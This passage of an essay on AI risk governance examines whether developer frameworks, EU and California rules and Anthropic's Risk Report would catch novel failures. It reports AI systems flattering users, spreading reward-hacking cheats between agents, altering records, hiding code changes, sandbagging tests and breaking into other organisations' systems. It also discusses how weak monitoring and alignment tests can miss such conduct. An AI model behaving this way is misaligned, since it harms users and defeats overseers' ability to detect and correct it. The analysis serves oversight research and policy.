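The next table shows whether the two research lists, from 2016 and 2021, contained each failure.

| Failure | Class | Mechanism | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility after training on insecure code | Only on a generous reading | No | No |
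| Flattery in GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unintended actions on websites | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Yes | No | No |

None of the four appeared among the severe risks in the relevant developer's framework.

One can read this as a success for theory. The 2016 paper had only five entries and appeared before anyone had built a chatbot like ChatGPT, yet for three of the four failures, it named the class nine to ten years in advance. Its entries came mostly from reasoning about what happens when a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. That is encouraging for anyone trying to list failures nobody has seen, because they don't have to wait for an incident.

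But the five entries may cover so much only because they are broad. "Reward hacking" includes a program that scores points in a boat race by driving in circles, a chatbot that flatters people, and a team of agents that copy each other's cheats. A tester told to look for reward hacking still has to decide where to look. The same objection applies to a company that lists "adverse market conditions" and claims to have foreseen the loss of a loan.

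The flattery case shows that this objection has limits. That entry was specific enough to direct a test, and researchers had already published tests for sycophancy, but OpenAI did not use one at release. With the websites and the spreading cheats, the class indicated fairly well what could go wrong, but not where. Only the hostility that followed training on insecure code seems to have been impossible to list in advance.

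In three of the four cases, the developer or its customers had recently changed how a model learned or worked, by adding a training signal, giving it access to the web or putting it in a team. A developer could therefore go through its known classes of failure whenever it makes such a change and ask how each might appear in the new conditions. With five classes and six major changes a year, that would be 30 questions, which a few people could manage. This advice benefits from hindsight, and some of the answers would be wrong.

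A developer can't count "misalignment", so a register entry is more useful if it names specific behaviours that the developer can look for and count. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was standing in for someone else.

### How a framework admits a new risk

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets five conditions for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, meaning that somebody can describe how it would happen. It must be measurable, and it must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

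These conditions are sensible for deciding when to require expensive safeguards, since a company can't guard against a danger it can't measure. But new kinds of failure have difficulty meeting them. In January 2025, nobody could have described how training a model on insecure code would lead to hostility, and no test for this existed, so the risk would have failed the first two conditions even if someone had proposed it. Flattery was plausible and measurable but probably not severe enough to qualify.

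OpenAI has a second list for such cases. It contains areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all the conditions for the first list, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. The company can study these areas without committing to particular safeguards. The list is useful only for dangers that someone has already imagined and proposed.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, dealt with this more directly. Under the heading of unknown unknowns, OpenAI promised to run a continual process for identifying "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". It also acknowledged that its list of tracked risks was almost certainly incomplete. In the 2025 version, a general risk assessment draws on the company's own research and on outside experts, and OpenAI "may decide" to track what it finds. The company can still add a new risk under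 this text. But the search for unknown categories is no longer a separate commitment, so an outsider has less to hold it to. (It isn't clear that the original promise ever produced an entry that nobody had thought of in 2023.)

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is more demanding. Besides the four risks it names, developers must compile a list of other possible severe risks, using information about serious incidents and near misses. They must consider a list of worrying tendencies, including collusion between AI systems, and do some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour rather than a known fault. Open-ended testing is probably the only requirement that could have caught the hostility that appeared after narrow training, which Betley and co-authors discovered by accident. However, a developer can comply by doing very little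 of it, because an auditor can confirm that the testing took place but not how thoroughly the testers looked.

Incident reports could add entries that nobody imagined, if the rules required companies to report the right events. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the law's incident categories require actual harm, but one applies without it, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test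 designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Probably none of the four failures would clearly have triggered a report. Two were laboratory findings, the website actions had minimal effects, and any serious harm from flattery would have been hard to trace to the update. The public knows about the website actions because Anthropic chose to publish them. An early sign of a new kind of failure is likely to be a small, odd event like these, far below the reporting thresholds. Regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports if the thresholds were lower, but a brief quarterly summary of unexplained behaviour would be a reasonable compromise.

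Adding a risk to a framework doesn't determine what the company will do about it. Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Would the developer notice?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August makes an unusually explicit attempt to account for what is missing from its own list. In simplified form, it divides the total risk of catastrophe from misaligned models into three parts:

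$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first part is the risk that misalignment arises by itself and does harm by one of the eight listed routes. The second is the risk from routes not on the list, and the third is the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned.

Few corporate registers have a row for unlisted risks, so Anthropic deserves some credit for including one. The company rates this risk low, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". It argues, roughly, that its staff thought carefully and these were the routes they could come up with. That is weak evidence, because the students and mechanics who saw an incomplete diagram of why a car won't start also thought that "all other problems" was a small category. The Good-Turing estimate would not solve the problem either, because every new model changes the source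 of the events. Anthropic does acknowledge as a limitation that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Much of the rest of the report relies on not having seen signs of serious misalignment. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the company would have been to see them. Let $p$ be the chance, before any testing, that a model has a serious hidden problem, and let $d$ be the chance that the tests would reveal it. If the tests find nothing, the remaining chance is

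$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the tests would catch 90% of problems ($d = 0.9$), a clean result lowers the chance of a problem to about 1%. If they would catch only 30% ($d = 0.3$), the chance is still about 7%. The clean result looks the same in both cases, so a company that doesn't know $d$ can't tell which one it is in.

In an October review by the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities at the time, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there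 were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed. If those conclusions are right, the low rating will become less reliable as models improve, because it depends on models lacking abilities they may later gain. Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

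An AI incident has already gone undetected for months. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and took some reassurance from the weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). An early version of the model had broken into other organisations' systems in January, during one of the misconfigured exercises, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR was not wrong about public use, because the break-in happened in testing, but the model's known record was missing an incident.

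Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access. It used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that its first scan had flagged, and found no further incident as serious as the four it already knew about. This is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, because a search has to start with a description of what to look for.

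Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole field has this difficulty. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to pass them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence behind their risk ratings so outsiders can judge it.

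Even when a company lists a risk and defines a warning level for it, it can be hard to tell whether that level has been reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much. This time METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
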